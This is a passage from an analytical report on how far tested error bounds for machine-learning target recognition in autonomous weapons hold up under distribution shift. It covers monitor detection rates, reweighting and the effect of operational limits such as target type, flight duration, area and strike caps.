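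| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | None | 75.3% | Not stated |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | New labels | Nothing certified | 0% |

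Reweighting with estimated ratios missed the 90% target. Reweighting could not help with the conditional shift, because the mix of inputs had not changed. New labels restored the precision after a 5% shift, but only by roughly halving coverage. After a 10% shift, the program could no longer act.

The change was also hard to detect. The monitor checked the right answer for 5% of the traffic, but within 2,000 probes it detected a 2.5% conditional shift only 11.3% of the time. The figures do not carry over to weapons, because they come from text classifiers with a 90% target. But a monitor that rarely detects a 2.5% change has no prospect of detecting a change of one in 10,000 in a similar number of cases.

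Some systems adapt without new labels. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a method that predicts from camera images whether a vehicle will stay safe, and adjusts the predictor when the images change. The adjustment reduced false positives on simulated racing cars and small physical ones. It uses only the images, so it could not correct for a change in how images relate to safety.

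### How long a monitor takes to notice

If a weapon's misidentification rate rises from one in a million engagements to one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 engagements to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. A single error in that many engagements would be strong evidence of a change, since at the old rate the chance of seeing one would be only 3%.

With perfect reporting, the army could stop using the weapon after a single misidentification, which would take 10,000 engagements to occur on average. But if investigators recognise only one misidentification in ten, it would take about 300,000 engagements to have a 95% chance of recognising at least one, and by then the weapon will have struck about 30 wrong targets. Investigators may well miss most misidentifications, because a burnt-out lorry seldom shows who was using it.

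This kind of monitoring also fails when errors occur together, because the strikes may be over before anyone has examined the first. Retraining the network in response may require repeating both the testing and the legal review.

A monitor that uses only the images can compare the day's traffic with the test after a few hundred vehicles, without waiting for an error. It might detect snow or a sudden shortage of troop carriers, but it would not detect the returned lorries or a single rare paint scheme.

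### Keeping the field close to the test

Limits on where and how a unit may use a weapon change the field profile itself. They serve a legal purpose, but they can also make the assumptions behind a failure bound more plausible, though each type of limit helps with a different kind of shift.

Limiting targets to certain types, such as tanks and armoured troop carriers, deals with changes of meaning like the return of the farm lorries. The network may still mistake a lorry for a tank, but testers can measure how often it does.

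A limit on flight duration leaves less time for the traffic to change after somebody last checked it. If there is a 1% chance each hour that the road fills with fleeing civilians, the chance that this happens is 5.9% during a six-hour flight and 0.17% during a ten-minute flight.

Limiting the area where a weapon is used can exclude places the test did not cover, such as a town with unfamiliar buses. But vehicles from outside can still drive into that area, so the unit has to keep watching the road.

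Limiting use can also weaken a bound if the testers averaged over wider conditions. Suppose a test on all roads at all hours supports a bound of one in a million on the failure rate, but only 1% of the trials took place at night. If the army then restricts the munition to night flights, the bound rises to one in 10,000, because every failure might occur at night. The army has to choose the limits before testing and run enough trials within them.

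The ICRC's proposed limit on the number of strikes bounds misidentifications without any assumption about conditions in the field. A unit that launches ten munitions, each able to strike once, cannot misidentify more than ten targets, whatever the enemy does. If it investigates those strikes before launching ten more, it may also discover a large shift early. At a misidentification rate of one in ten, the first ten strikes have a 65% chance of including at least one error.
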